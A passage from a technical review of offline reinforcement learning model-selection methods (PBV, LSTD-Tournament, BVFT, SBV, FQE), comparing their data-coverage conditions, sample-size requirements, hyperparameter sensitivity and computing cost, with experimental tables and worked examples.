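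The ratios must be estimated from the logged data, and errors in them add to the bound. Van der Laan and colleagues fit several ratios with FORE and choose between them with a similar tournament. Its test functions are the logarithms of the quotients of two ratios, and it needs no coercivity condition.

Estimated ratios can be extreme, so the researchers discard candidates that put nearly all the weight on a few transitions. They then temper the selected candidate by raising each ratio to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. With $T=5$, a ratio of 32 becomes 2 before rescaling. As $T$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the method approaches unweighted PBV.

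These forms of PBV evaluate a fixed policy. For problems closer to finding $Q^*$, the paper proves a guarantee for a version with a smoothed maximum over actions, but all the candidates must be near a starting function that is already close to the solution.

### Results on Hopper and DeepOPE

Van der Laan and colleagues reused Liu and colleagues' Hopper candidates and added a harder test on Fu and colleagues' DeepOPE benchmark. This test has 220 settings, combining four simulated robots, five logs of different quality per robot and 11 target policies. For each setting they trained 60 candidates with FQE, one for each combination of four network designs, three learning rates and five training lengths. Such candidates do not normally include the exact $Q^\pi$.

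The table gives the average absolute error in the policy's value for validation logs of 3,200 transitions. Hopper errors are in units of return. DeepOPE errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst target policies for the same robot.

| Selector | Hopper, 15 candidates | Hopper, poor coverage, 15 candidates | Hopper, 5 candidates | DeepOPE, 60 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
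| PBV, weighted ($T=5$) | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, plain | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

All the pairwise methods clearly beat the squared TD error. On Hopper, unweighted PBV also had a lower average error than both versions of LSTD-Tournament. With 15 candidates and ordinary coverage, its average error was 0.69 lower than the plain version's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 1.15. With poor coverage the difference was larger, at 1.24, but the interval included zero.

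On DeepOPE the pairwise methods performed almost equally, and none was accurate. An error of 0.6 means the estimate was typically off by more than half the distance between the best and the worst policy, which is too inaccurate for choosing between policies. Increasing the validation log to 51,200 transitions hardly changed the results, so too little validation data was not the main problem. Perhaps few of the 60 candidates were any good, or the logs covered too little of what the target policies do.

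The researchers then generated new logs in which the target policy controlled about one episode in 11. With candidates trained on these logs, the average error on the same four robots fell to 0.091 for unweighted PBV and 0.088 for weighted PBV. Both the training data and the validation data had improved, so it is unclear which mattered more, but the drop in error was far larger than any difference between the pairwise selectors.

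The weighted form also had more room to help on logs of this kind. In a similar experiment on Hopper, with 60 FQE candidates, it reduced the error from 16.61 to 12.85, though the interval for the difference included zero. With 51,200 transitions, the error was 16.73 without weights, 11.92 with them, and 11.25 with the less heavily tempered weights ($T=2$). In direct tests on Hopper, the tournament for ratios picked more accurate ratios than a rival method, but this did not consistently improve the final value estimates.

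Removing the penalty raised the error of unweighted PBV by 21 per cent on Hopper with 15 candidates and by 52 per cent with five, but lowered it by 1.6 per cent on DeepOPE. The theory suggests the reverse, since the Hopper sets contain the true function and the DeepOPE sets generally don't. Most of the Hopper intervals included zero, so it is unclear how much the penalty helps in practice. Comparing candidates with the zero function made a difference mainly under poor coverage, where it reduced the error on Hopper from 6.33 to 5.26.

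## The data coverage and sample size each method needs

In the experiments by van der Laan and colleagues, better logs helped more than a better choice of pairwise selector. Each method in the previous sections has a guarantee that holds only if the log meets its own condition. Most of these conditions can be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet, starting with importance sampling's and ending with BVFT's.

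### Coverage conditions in order of strength

The weakest condition is action coverage, which requires the behaviour policy to sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. Importance sampling needs action coverage to be unbiased, but this condition does not keep the variance small. Even if the candidate is at most $B$ times as likely as the behaviour policy to take any given action, the weight of an $H$-step episode can reach $B^H$.

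FQE needs a bounded concentrability coefficient $C$ for every candidate. When the log comes from one behaviour policy, action coverage makes $C$ finite, because the candidate reaches a state-action pair at step $h$ at most $B^h$ times as often as the behaviour policy does. But $C$ can be far smaller than $B^H$. Suppose the next state never depends on the action, the behaviour policy picks each of two actions with equal probability, and the candidate is deterministic. A 20-step episode whose actions all match the candidate's has an importance weight of about a million, but $C$ is 2, because the candidate visits every state as often as the behaviour policy does and takes its chosen action there twice as often.

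Because $C$ is the largest ratio, one rare state can dominate it. Xie and Jiang replace the largest ratio with an average over the log,

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

which never exceeds the largest $C$ in the set. Suppose a policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a state that makes up 0.01 per cent of the log, and otherwise matches the log closely. Its largest ratio is 100, but the average is about 2.

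For SBV and IBES, Liu and colleagues require $C$ to be bounded for all candidates and for an optimal policy. Much of the theory of training algorithms makes the stronger assumption that $C$ is bounded for every possible policy.

BVFT has the strictest condition. It limits the transition probabilities of the environment directly. As stated in *Batch Value-Function Approximation with Only Realizability*, constants $C_{\mathcal A}$ and $C_{\mathcal S}$ must exist such that, for all states and actions,

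$$\mu(a \mid s) \ge \frac{1}{C_{\mathcal A}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\mu(s')} \le C_{\mathcal S}.$$

The second inequality must also hold with the starting distribution in place of $P$. The $C$ in BVFT's guarantee is the product $C_{\mathcal S} C_{\mathcal A}$.

This condition bounds $C$ for every policy. After the first step, any policy's state distribution is an average of one-step distributions $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$, and if none of these exceeds $C_{\mathcal S}\,\mu$ anywhere, their average doesn't either.

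The reverse is not true. For example, a log might cover 1,000 equally common types of patient, each of which moves to its own follow-up state whatever the treatment. Doctors choose between two treatments at random at both steps, so every policy has a $C$ of at most 2. But each follow-up state makes up 1/2,000 of the log and follows its own patient type with certainty, so $C_{\mathcal S}$ is 2,000 and BVFT's $C$ is 4,000.

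BVFT's condition is easier to meet when a few causes produce many states. Suppose every treatment leads to one of five medical conditions, and each produces patient records from its own fixed distribution. New patients also start with one of these five conditions. If the log contains the five conditions equally often and two treatments equally often, BVFT's $C$ is at most 10, however many distinct records exist.

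BVFT needs the stricter condition because it groups states. The average target of a group mixes the next states of all its members, so errors can spread along paths that no policy could take in the real environment. A bound on how often real policies visit a state doesn't limit errors along those paths, but the bound on $P$ does, because an average of transition probabilities is never larger than the largest of them.

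### Conditions that depend on the candidates' values

LSTD-Tournament and pairwise Bellman validation (PBV) have conditions that don't fit into this order, because they involve the candidate Q-functions as well as the log. Both methods evaluate one policy $\pi$ at a time. LSTD-Tournament compares a candidate $q_i$ with $Q^\pi$ through the matrix

$$A = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\,\big(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s',\pi)\big)^{\!\top}\big], \qquad \phi = (q_i,\, Q^\pi)^{\!\top},$$

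where $\phi(s',\pi)$ averages over the policy's next actions. The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ must stay away from zero. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the method, regard this as a form of coverage because $A$ changes with the logged distribution.

Unweighted PBV needs coercivity, which requires $|\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(h-\gamma h')]| \ge \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^2]$ for every difference $h$ between the best candidate and another one.

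The two conditions are easiest to compare when the log is on-policy, meaning that it follows the stationary distribution of $\pi$. Any function $h$ then has the same mean square now and one step later, so $\mathbb{E}_\mu[hh']$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^2]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(h-\gamma h')] \ge (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^2].$$

Coercivity therefore holds with $\kappa = 1-\gamma$ for any set of candidates. For LSTD-Tournament, the same inequality implies that $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is at least $1-\gamma$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$. That eigenvalue is positive when the two functions are clearly different but approaches zero as they become more alike.

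With other logs, coercivity depends on how much the distribution changes in a single step. Let $C_1$ be the largest ratio between how common a state-action pair is one step after the logged pairs, if $\pi$ chooses the next action, and how common it is in the log. Van der Laan and colleagues show that coercivity holds with

$$\kappa = 1 - \gamma\sqrt{C_1}$$

whenever this is positive. For $\gamma=0.9$, $C_1$ must be below 1.23, and for $\gamma=0.99$ below 1.02. They call this condition overly strong, and coercivity can hold without it.

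A small $C$ is not enough for coercivity. In the earlier example, the policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. A third of the log was in state 1, and PBV could not be used to distinguish a wrong candidate from the true one. After one step of the policy, the state is always 2, so $C_1$ is 1.5 and the formula gives no positive $\kappa$. Yet the policy's own $C$ is only 1.35, and FQE with a table would still work.

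Coercivity does not guarantee a small $C$ either. If the log contains only state 2, it is on-policy and $\kappa$ is 0.1, but it has no data on state 1, where every episode starts. PBV's guarantee then bounds the error in state 2 but not the error in the policy's estimated value.

Coercivity is easier to estimate than the other conditions because both of its averages involve only the candidates and the log. A user can estimate the ratio of these averages for every pair of candidates, whereas estimating $C$ requires knowing which states a policy would visit.

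The theory for weighted PBV requires a bounded occupancy ratio, and so a bounded $C$ for the target policy, instead of coercivity. The log must also contain every pair that the policy can reach in one step from a logged pair.

### Whether the log must cover an optimal policy

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Bellman-error selection looks more demanding than FQE because it also requires data on an optimal policy. That requirement would rule out many applications. A hospital, for example, usually wants a new policy because it suspects its doctors' decisions are not optimal, and the log may not contain the best treatments.

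The extra requirement comes from the proof of the guarantee. The proof first shows that the chosen policy is close to an optimal policy $\pi^*$, and then uses the fact that the best candidate $\pi^\dagger$ cannot be better than $\pi^*$. The first step needs data along the path of $\pi^*$, even though the goal was only to compare the chosen policy with $\pi^\dagger$.

The two-term bound holds for any comparison policy, so we can insert $\pi^\dagger$ directly:

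$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi_q) \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}\big[(\mathcal{T}q - q)(s_h,a_h)\big] + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}\big[(q - \mathcal{T}q)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Both sums now follow the path of a candidate. Let $C_\Pi$ be the largest concentrability coefficient among the candidates. The remaining steps are the same as before, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ they give

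$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi_q) \le 2H\sqrt{C_\Pi\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

When the goal is to choose well within the candidate set, the requirements don't involve an optimal policy. Bellman-error selection needs the same data coverage as fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), but unlike FQE, it also requires a candidate with a small Bellman error.

This agrees with the general result in the 2020 paper by Xie and Jiang. Their lemma allows any comparison policy, while their main guarantee compares the chosen function with the best greedy policy in a class. The guarantee's coefficient, $C_{\text{eff}}$, includes only the greedy policies of that class. They note that the guarantee can also use an outside policy, such as $\pi^*$, for comparison if the coefficient includes that policy. Their theorem concerns training, but a finite set of candidates is also a class of functions.

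If the logged data covers an optimal policy, a small Bellman error implies that the chosen policy is nearly optimal among all policies, whatever the other candidates are. Without that coverage, it implies only that the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best candidate. OPE can't provide the first guarantee, because a high estimate doesn't limit how much better an unknown policy might be.

### An example with three actions

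Suppose a policy makes a single decision between actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, which have rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The log contains $a$ and $b$ equally often but never $c$. With one decision, the Bellman backup is the reward, so a candidate's Bellman error is its mean squared error on $a$ and $b$.

| Predictions for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Greedy action | True value | Bellman error on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
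| 0.5, 0.45, 0 | $a$ | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 0, 0.6, 0 | $b$ | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0 | $b$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | $c$ | 1.0 | 0 |

With only the first two candidates, Bellman-error selection picks the function that predicts 0.5 and 0.45, and so deploys $a$. OPE averages the logged rewards for each action and picks $b$, which is better by 0.1. The log covers both candidates well ($C_\Pi = 2$), so poor coverage does not explain the wrong choice. Neither function has zero Bellman error, and the one with the better policy is very wrong about $a$, an action its policy never takes. The bound allows a loss of up to $2\sqrt{2 \times 0.01125} = 0.3$.

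If we add the candidate that predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0, Bellman-error selection also picks $b$. The candidate-set error and the bound on the loss within the set are now both zero, though the log still contains nothing about the optimal action, $c$. So selection within the set can succeed without data on an optimal policy. But the selected policy is 0.4 below the optimum, and its Bellman error of zero does not reflect this gap.

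If the log contained all three actions equally often, the same three candidates would have errors of 0.34, 0.42 and 0.33. The selector would still pick $b$, but someone could see from the large errors that no candidate had learned the rewards, and might train a new one. The bound within the set would become weaker, because the candidate-set error would rise from 0 to 0.33.

Candidates like the one that predicts 0 for $c$ are common in offline reinforcement learning. Conservative algorithms such as CQL lower the predicted values of actions missing from the log, so their greedy policies tend to choose actions that appear in it.

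The fourth candidate predicts 0.9 for $c$. Its Bellman error on the log is also zero, so $b$ and $c$ tie under Bellman-error selection. Among OPE methods, plain importance sampling gives $c$ an estimate of zero because no logged decision matches it, and FQE returns whatever its regression predicts for an action without data. The log would be identical if $c$'s reward were 0 instead of 1.0, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether this candidate is the best of the four or the worst.

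### Good coverage of features

Even with good coverage, a moderate amount of data may not be enough. Wang and colleagues assume that every policy's value function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the log covers those features as evenly as possible, so that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is $1/d$, its maximum. In ordinary regression, these assumptions would allow accurate predictions from a moderate sample, but Wang and colleagues prove that any OPE method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples in the worst case.

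The example has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The special state's feature vector is the sum of $d/2$ basic feature vectors divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Values are linear in the features, so the special state's value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of taking the first of the two actions in an ordinary state. That action leads to the special state of the next step, so an error in the last step's rewards grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ at every step on the way back to the start.

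For $d=8$ and 10 steps, the error doubles at each step and grows by a factor of 1,024. The evaluated policy starts in the special state, and its value is either 0 or 1, depending on whether a noisy reward of $\pm 1$ at the last step averages 0 or 1/1,024. Distinguishing these two averages takes on the order of a million observations, and about a trillion for 20 steps.

The special states never occur in the log, so the policy's $C$ is infinite, even though the features of the ordinary states span every direction. The result shows that covering the features is a much weaker condition than covering the states.

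Wang and colleagues also analyse when least-squares evaluation, the linear form of FQE, works. If the features can represent $Q^\pi$ but are not Bellman complete, the bound on the squared error contains the product of the shift factors $C_h$ over all steps. Each factor measures how much the logged features differ from those one step later under the target policy. A factor of 1.1 at each of 20 steps multiplies the bound by 6.7, while a factor of 2 multiplies it by about a million. With Bellman completeness and good feature coverage, a polynomial number of samples is enough.

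### Good coverage of states

Bounding $C$ for every policy rules out this example, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that such a bound is still not enough. In its lower-bound construction, $C$ is at most 16 and there are only two candidate functions, one of which is the exact value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs at least about $S^{1/3}$ transitions to find a nearly optimal policy, where $S$ is the number of states.

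The environment has one real decision. Action 1 leads to a known reward of $3/8$. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, chosen at random from a "reachable" subset, and then to end state X, with reward 1, or Y, with reward 0. No policy can reach the other intermediate states, but the log contains them too. They lead to Y or to another end state, Z. The log has no transitions from Z, so Z's reward is unknown. There are two possible versions of the environment (the table omits the discount factor).

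| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shares of X, Y and Z after a logged intermediate state | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Action 1 is better in version 1, and action 2 is better in version 2. If no intermediate state occurs twice in the log, the two versions produce exactly the same kind of data. Only repeated visits to a state can help distinguish the versions, for instance because X follows the same state twice in a row more often in version 2. With a million intermediate states, a log needs over a thousand transitions from them before a repeat is likely. With camera images or detailed patient records, exact repeats may never occur.

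In version 2, the candidate that belongs to version 1 predicts 1/4 for every intermediate state. Its backup is 1/2 for reachable states and 1/6 for unreachable ones, so its mean squared Bellman error on these states is about 0.02. But the backups average exactly 1/4, so a regression can detect the error only if it can tell reachable states from unreachable ones. BVFT puts all the intermediate states into one group because each candidate gives them all the same value. The average target then matches the prediction, and both candidates score zero.

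The extra states in the log cause the difficulty, which the paper calls over-coverage. If the log contained only reachable intermediate states, the share of them that led to X would immediately give the value of action 2.

One might hope to avoid it by using only data that real policies have generated. For such data, the paper proves a second bound on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

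for any $C$ of at least 64. The problem therefore persists, but this bound is weak when coverage is fairly good. For $C=64$, the middle term is only 4, and it reaches a million only at $C=640$.

### How BVFT's guarantee fits with the lower bounds

The amount of data in BVFT's guarantee does not grow with the number of states. This is consistent with the lower bounds because BVFT's coverage condition excludes both examples. In the two-version environment, logged states lead to Z with probability at least 1/2, but no logged transition starts in Z, so the ratio $P(s'\mid s,a)/\mu(s')$ is infinite. If the log did include transitions from Z, their reward would immediately show which version was real.

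For methods that assume only that the candidates contain the true value function, the required sample size depends on what the log covers. If the log covers only the features, the sample size can grow exponentially with the horizon. If it covers every policy's states, the sample size can grow with the number of states. Under the one-step bound, a polynomial amount of data is enough. The 2021 paper concludes that BVFT's condition cannot be relaxed much.

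FQE, SBV and IBES can work with weaker coverage because they assume more about their function classes. In the two-version environment, a regression class that contains every possible backup needs a different function for each possible subset of reachable states. The number of functions is therefore exponential in the number of states. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of that number, so it still grows with the number of states. Regression helps only when there is a pattern to learn, for example if reachable patients have similar records.

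Deterministic environments avoid the problem because the TD error equals the Bellman error. A bounded $C$ and a candidate set containing $Q^*$ are then enough.

### How much data the guarantees require

Bellman-error selection would need a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ to keep the loss within $\varepsilon$ if its estimation error were of order $1/\sqrt n$, as it is for most averages. This is because the loss grows with the square root of the Bellman error. In the earlier 20-step example, a loss of at most 1 required a Bellman error of 1/6,400, which would take about 41 million transitions at that rate.

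The actual rate is better if one candidate has a Bellman error of zero and the regression class contains the backups of all candidates. The estimation error then shrinks as $1/n$, and in the same example 6,400 transitions would be enough, leaving out constants. Xie and Jiang prove a bound of this kind for the difference of two squares on which IBES is based. To come within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the best policy in the class, it takes on the order of

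$$\frac{C_{\text{eff}}\,\ln(|\mathcal{Q}||\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

transitions, where $|\mathcal{Q}|$ is the number of candidates and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the size of the regression class. If every candidate has some error, the bound also contains a term that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, but this term never exceeds the larger of the other two, up to constants.

For $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a coefficient of 4, this formula gives 40,000 samples, ignoring the logarithm. BVFT's formula gives $1.6\times10^{13}$, and its coefficient is usually larger too. Both are worst-case figures, and BVFT did well with 50,000 transitions in Zhang and Jiang's experiments. But the gap shows how many more samples the theoretical guarantee requires without a regression class.

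LSTD-Tournament and PBV avoid both the regression and the slow rate. They can still require large samples, because halving $\sigma_{\min}$ or $\kappa$ quadruples the required sample size. For an on-policy log with $\gamma=0.99$, PBV's $\kappa$ is 0.01, which multiplies the sample size by 10,000. For weighted PBV, the error from estimating the occupancy ratio contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}$, which multiplies the sample size by a million for the same $\gamma$. Choosing among twenty policies with either method also requires suitable data and good candidate functions for each policy.

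Most of these formulas assume independent transitions, but real logs contain long runs of similar states. Van der Laan and colleagues account for this with a number $g_b$ between 0 and 1, which measures how quickly the states in the logged process stop depending on earlier ones. A log of $n$ transitions then counts as $n g_b$ independent ones, so 100,000 transitions with $g_b = 0.05$ count as 5,000.

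In the table below, $\varepsilon$ is the lost return for SBV, IBES and BVFT. For importance sampling, FQE and LSTD-Tournament it is the error in one policy's estimated value, and for PBV it is the error in the Q-function. SBV has no finite-sample guarantee, so its row shows the rate for the estimate that IBES uses.

| Method | Coverage | Condition on the candidates | Condition on the function class | Sample size |
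|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Action coverage | None | None | $1/\varepsilon^2$, times up to $B^H$ |
| FQE | Bounded $C$ for all candidates | None | Bellman complete | $1/\varepsilon^2$, times $C$ |
| SBV, IBES | Bounded $C$ for all candidates; also for an optimal policy if the result must be near the optimum | One has a small Bellman error | Regression can represent the backups (SBV) or Bellman errors (IBES) | $1/\varepsilon^2$ if one candidate has zero error |
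| BVFT | One-step bound on transition probabilities | One is close to $Q^*$ | None | $1/\varepsilon^4$, times $C^2$ |
| LSTD-Tournament | $\sigma_{\min}$ away from zero | One equals $Q^\pi$ | None | $1/\varepsilon^2$, times $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$ |
| PBV, unweighted | Coercivity | One is close to $Q^\pi$ | None | $1/\varepsilon^2$, times $1/\kappa^2$ |
| PBV, weighted | Bounded $C$ for the target policy, and one-step coverage | One is close to $Q^\pi$ | One estimated occupancy ratio is accurate | $1/\varepsilon^2$, times up to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ |

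## Hyperparameters and computing cost of the selector itself

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the selector's own settings have already been chosen. An engineer who wants to use FQE to choose a learning rate for training must first choose FQE's own learning rate, network and number of rounds. Paine and colleagues found that FQE could often rank policies well, but left the choice of these settings as an open problem. Zhang and Jiang call this a chicken-and-egg situation. An engineer could choose the settings by testing policies in the environment, but would have little need for FQE if such testing were possible.

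### How far FQE depends on its settings

Zitovsky and colleagues measured the effect in their bicycle and mobile health simulations. For each task, they ran FQE with two training algorithms and recorded the average true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the three policies each version ranked highest. For the bicycle, FQE used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The two forests differed in their trees' minimum node size (the smallest group of transitions a tree may form) and in how many input variables the trees considered at each split. For mobile health, FQE used quadratic functions with or without a penalty on large weights.

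| Task | FQE's training algorithm | Value of top three policies | How the top-ranked candidate was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Forest, node size 625, 5 variables | 0.239 | Forest, node size 1, 1 variable |
| Bicycle | Forest, node size 5, 3 variables | 0.878 | Same as FQE |
| Mobile health | Quadratic, penalty 100 | 0 | Same as FQE |
| Mobile health | Quadratic, no penalty | 0.984 | Same as FQE |

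The table covers only two settings per task, so it shows how widely FQE's results can vary but not how FQE does with a typical setting. Still, changing one number took FQE from useless to nearly perfect on the mobile health task.

In three of the four cases, FQE gave the highest rank to a candidate trained with its own algorithm, probably because the two make the same errors. In the hospital whose doctors never discharged a patient who was worse, a learner whose regression overvalues discharge will discharge everyone, and FQE with the same regression will assign that policy a high value.

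The Atari experiments fit this explanation. FQE used the standard shallow network and usually ranked the shallow candidates above the deep ones, although the best policies for Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest came from deep networks. FQE worked much better for choosing when to stop training a given network, where all the candidates had the same design. Because of the computation required, Zitovsky and colleagues ran FQE on only one log per game.

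### Which settings a log can tune

A selector's hyperparameter can be tuned on logged data if some held-out loss is lowest at the value where the selector works best. Most selectors have such a loss for some of their hyperparameters, but few have one for all of them.

| Selector | Settings that a log can tune | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Model of the behaviour policy | Cap on the weights, if used |
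| FQE | None by its own loss | Network, learning rate, number of rounds, divergence cut-off |
| SBV, IBES | Regression class, length of training | Which classes to try |
| BVFT | Grid, by a heuristic rule | Which grids to try |
| LSTD-Tournament | None | Scaling of the test functions |
| Weighted PBV | Model of the occupancy ratio | Tempering |

For importance sampling, the engineer can fit several models of the behaviour policy and keep the one that gives the held-out actions the highest likelihood, as Zitovsky and colleagues did on Atari. Good tuning does not remove the variance, though. On the bicycle task they knew the behaviour policy exactly, yet the estimate was zero for almost every candidate. The rider had nine possible actions, and the first non-zero reward usually came after nearly 100 steps, so practically no logged episode matched a candidate policy's actions for that long.

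A common remedy is to clip the weights by lowering every weight above some cap to the cap. Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the clipped estimator is sensitive to this setting. In the hospital example, a quarter of the episodes match policy C, with a weight of 4 and an average return of 0.9. A cap of 3 lowers the estimate for C from 0.9 to 0.675. Current practice has a weight of 1 in every episode and keeps its value of 0.72, so the hospital would reject a better policy. The hospital could detect the problem from the log, because the clipped weights for C average 0.75 instead of 1. But it couldn't determine the right cap this way, since a higher cap brings back the variance that clipping was meant to reduce.

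FQE has no comparable held-out loss, because its targets change whenever its network does. For the same reason, Zitovsky and colleagues could not tell when to stop training it, and they ran it for many more passes over the data than they used for SBV's regression.

An engineer can at least discard runs that have diverged, as FQE runs often did in the 2025 work by Liu and colleagues. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy is worth more than 100, so any estimate above that, such as 5,000, must be wrong. But if FQE drifts to 60 for a policy worth 20, the estimate passes this test. Using the highest logged return as the cut-off would catch more errors, but would also discard correct estimates for policies better than anything in the log. And if every run for a policy diverges, dropping the policy penalises it for a failure of FQE.

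SBV and IBES are the easiest selectors to tune because their regressions have fixed targets, so held-out error can guide the choice of model. For mobile health, SBV could choose between random forests and polynomials separately for each candidate. On Atari, Zitovsky and colleagues used one network design for three games and a simpler one for Pong. They also used held-out error to guide a shortcut, in which each network started from the weights of the previous candidate's network. They restarted from random weights after five candidates in Pong but after every candidate in Asterix. An engineer still has to think of a suitable regression class.

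BVFT chooses the grid with the lowest score. This rule has no general guarantee, but in Zhang and Jiang's experiments it did almost exactly as well as the best fixed grid chosen with hindsight. It can fail if the list includes an extremely coarse grid. For example, if rewards average 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a function that predicts 2 everywhere has an average target of $0.2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2$. If the grid puts everything in one group, this function scores zero, although it contains no information about which action to take. Zhang and Jiang suggest penalizing coarse grids, but they never saw this failure in practice and left the penalty out.

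LSTD-Tournament has no hyperparameter grid, but its user must decide whether to normalise the test functions. On Hopper, the better choice depended on the number of candidates. A user of weighted PBV can choose the ratio model from the logged data, but not the tempering constant $T$. Lighter tempering did slightly better in one Hopper test, but van der Laan and colleagues could measure the difference only because they knew the true values.

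One simple selector, which ranks Q-functions by their average prediction on the log, has no hyperparameters. Zhang and Jiang found it surprisingly effective on Pendulum, LunarLander and Pong, but it failed badly on Acrobot and Seaquest. Their Atari results were similar with CQL, even though CQL is designed to give cautious predictions, which might be expected to help the selector.

### Several estimates per policy, with a Bellman check

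FQE's settings are hard to choose with FQE's own loss, but a selector from the other family can choose them. Zhang and Jiang proposed the following combination:

1. For each of $m$ policies, run FQE with $L$ different settings.
2. For each policy separately, score its $L$ fitted Q-functions by how well they satisfy the Bellman equation for that policy, and keep the best.
3. Rank the policies by the values that these functions predict.

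Step 2 uses BVFT-PE, a version of BVFT that replaces the maximum over next actions with the value of the action the policy would take. Suppose we run FQE with two settings on the hospital's usual coin-toss log. The first setting ignores whether the patient is better or worse at the second decision, and the second uses a full table. In the log, 65 per cent of patients get better, so the first setting values every discharge at 0.65.

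| Policy | True value | Coarse FQE | FQE with a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mild drug, discharge everyone | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| B: strong drug, discharge everyone | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| C: strong drug, keep those who are worse | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.9 |

An engineer who used only the coarse version would deploy policy A. BVFT-PE compares the two fits for each policy. The table's predictions put patients who are better and patients who are worse into different groups, which reveals the coarse fit's error. With enough data, BVFT-PE keeps the table's estimate for all three policies, and step 3 selects C.

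The Bellman check has to stay within one policy, because a low score shows only that the estimate is good, not that the policy is. Zhang and Jiang also tried scoring all $mL$ pairs together, with a bonus for high predictions:

$$\text{score}(\pi, q) = \text{BVFT-PE loss}(\pi, q) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[q(s,a)].$$

They then ranked each policy by its best-placed pair. If the sum of the signed one-step errors along the policy's path were known, subtracting it from the prediction would give the policy's exact value, and $\lambda$ would be unnecessary. But BVFT-PE measures the size of the errors over the log, so the right balance between loss and prediction is unknown. Suppose one pair has a loss of 0.1 and an average prediction of 0.9, and another has a loss of 0 and an average prediction of 0.8. The second pair ranks higher with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the first with $\lambda = 2$.

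Zhang and Jiang tested both versions on three simulated robots with continuous actions, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. With a single FQE setting, ranking policies by their FQE estimates worked as well as BVFT-PE. With several settings, both versions did about as well as the best setting or better. The version with $\lambda$ was slightly ahead, but they had tuned $\lambda$ on Hopper, one of the test tasks. BVFT-PE also gave more accurate value estimates than any single FQE setting used for all policies, which suggests that different policies need different settings.

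The theory is less encouraging. To choose among $L$ estimates for one policy, BVFT-PE needs on the order of

$$\frac{C^2 \ln(L/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^4}$$

transitions, where $C$ is BVFT's strict coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the Q-function as a fraction of the largest possible return. For $C=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 1.6 billion, leaving out logarithms. The corresponding figure for selecting a policy directly with BVFT was 10,000 times larger. The bound also contains the error of the best available estimate, multiplied by $(2+4\sqrt{C})/(1-\gamma)$, here 100.

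The combination needs at least one good FQE fit for each policy that matters, so someone still has to choose a sensible list of settings. Like any Bellman check, it can't detect errors about actions missing from the log. The FQE runs in these experiments used a million transitions, compared with 50,000 for BVFT-PE. Zhang and Jiang mention reusing the training data for FQE, but warn that this could cause serious problems when data is scarce.

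Other fixed-policy selectors, such as LSTD-Tournament and PBV, could replace BVFT-PE in step 2. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest using a version of SBV here, which could then also help select actor-critic policies. They expect Bellman error to work better for tuning FQE than for choosing policies, because FQE is meant to estimate values accurately, but they worry about how much computation this would take. They also cite a 2022 paper by Miyaguchi on choosing FQE's hyperparameters with an error guarantee. As of 2023, they thought there was no established procedure for tuning FQE.

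### What the selectors cost to run

Training a new model for each candidate takes the most computation. The table lists the computation needed for $m$ policies, where $L$ is the number of FQE settings.

| Selector | Models to train | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | None | One pass over the validation data per candidate |
| BVFT | None | $m^2$ comparisons for each grid |
| SBV, IBES | $m$ regressions for each class tried | One pass over the scoring data per candidate |
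| FQE | $m$ FQE runs | Predictions for the starting states |
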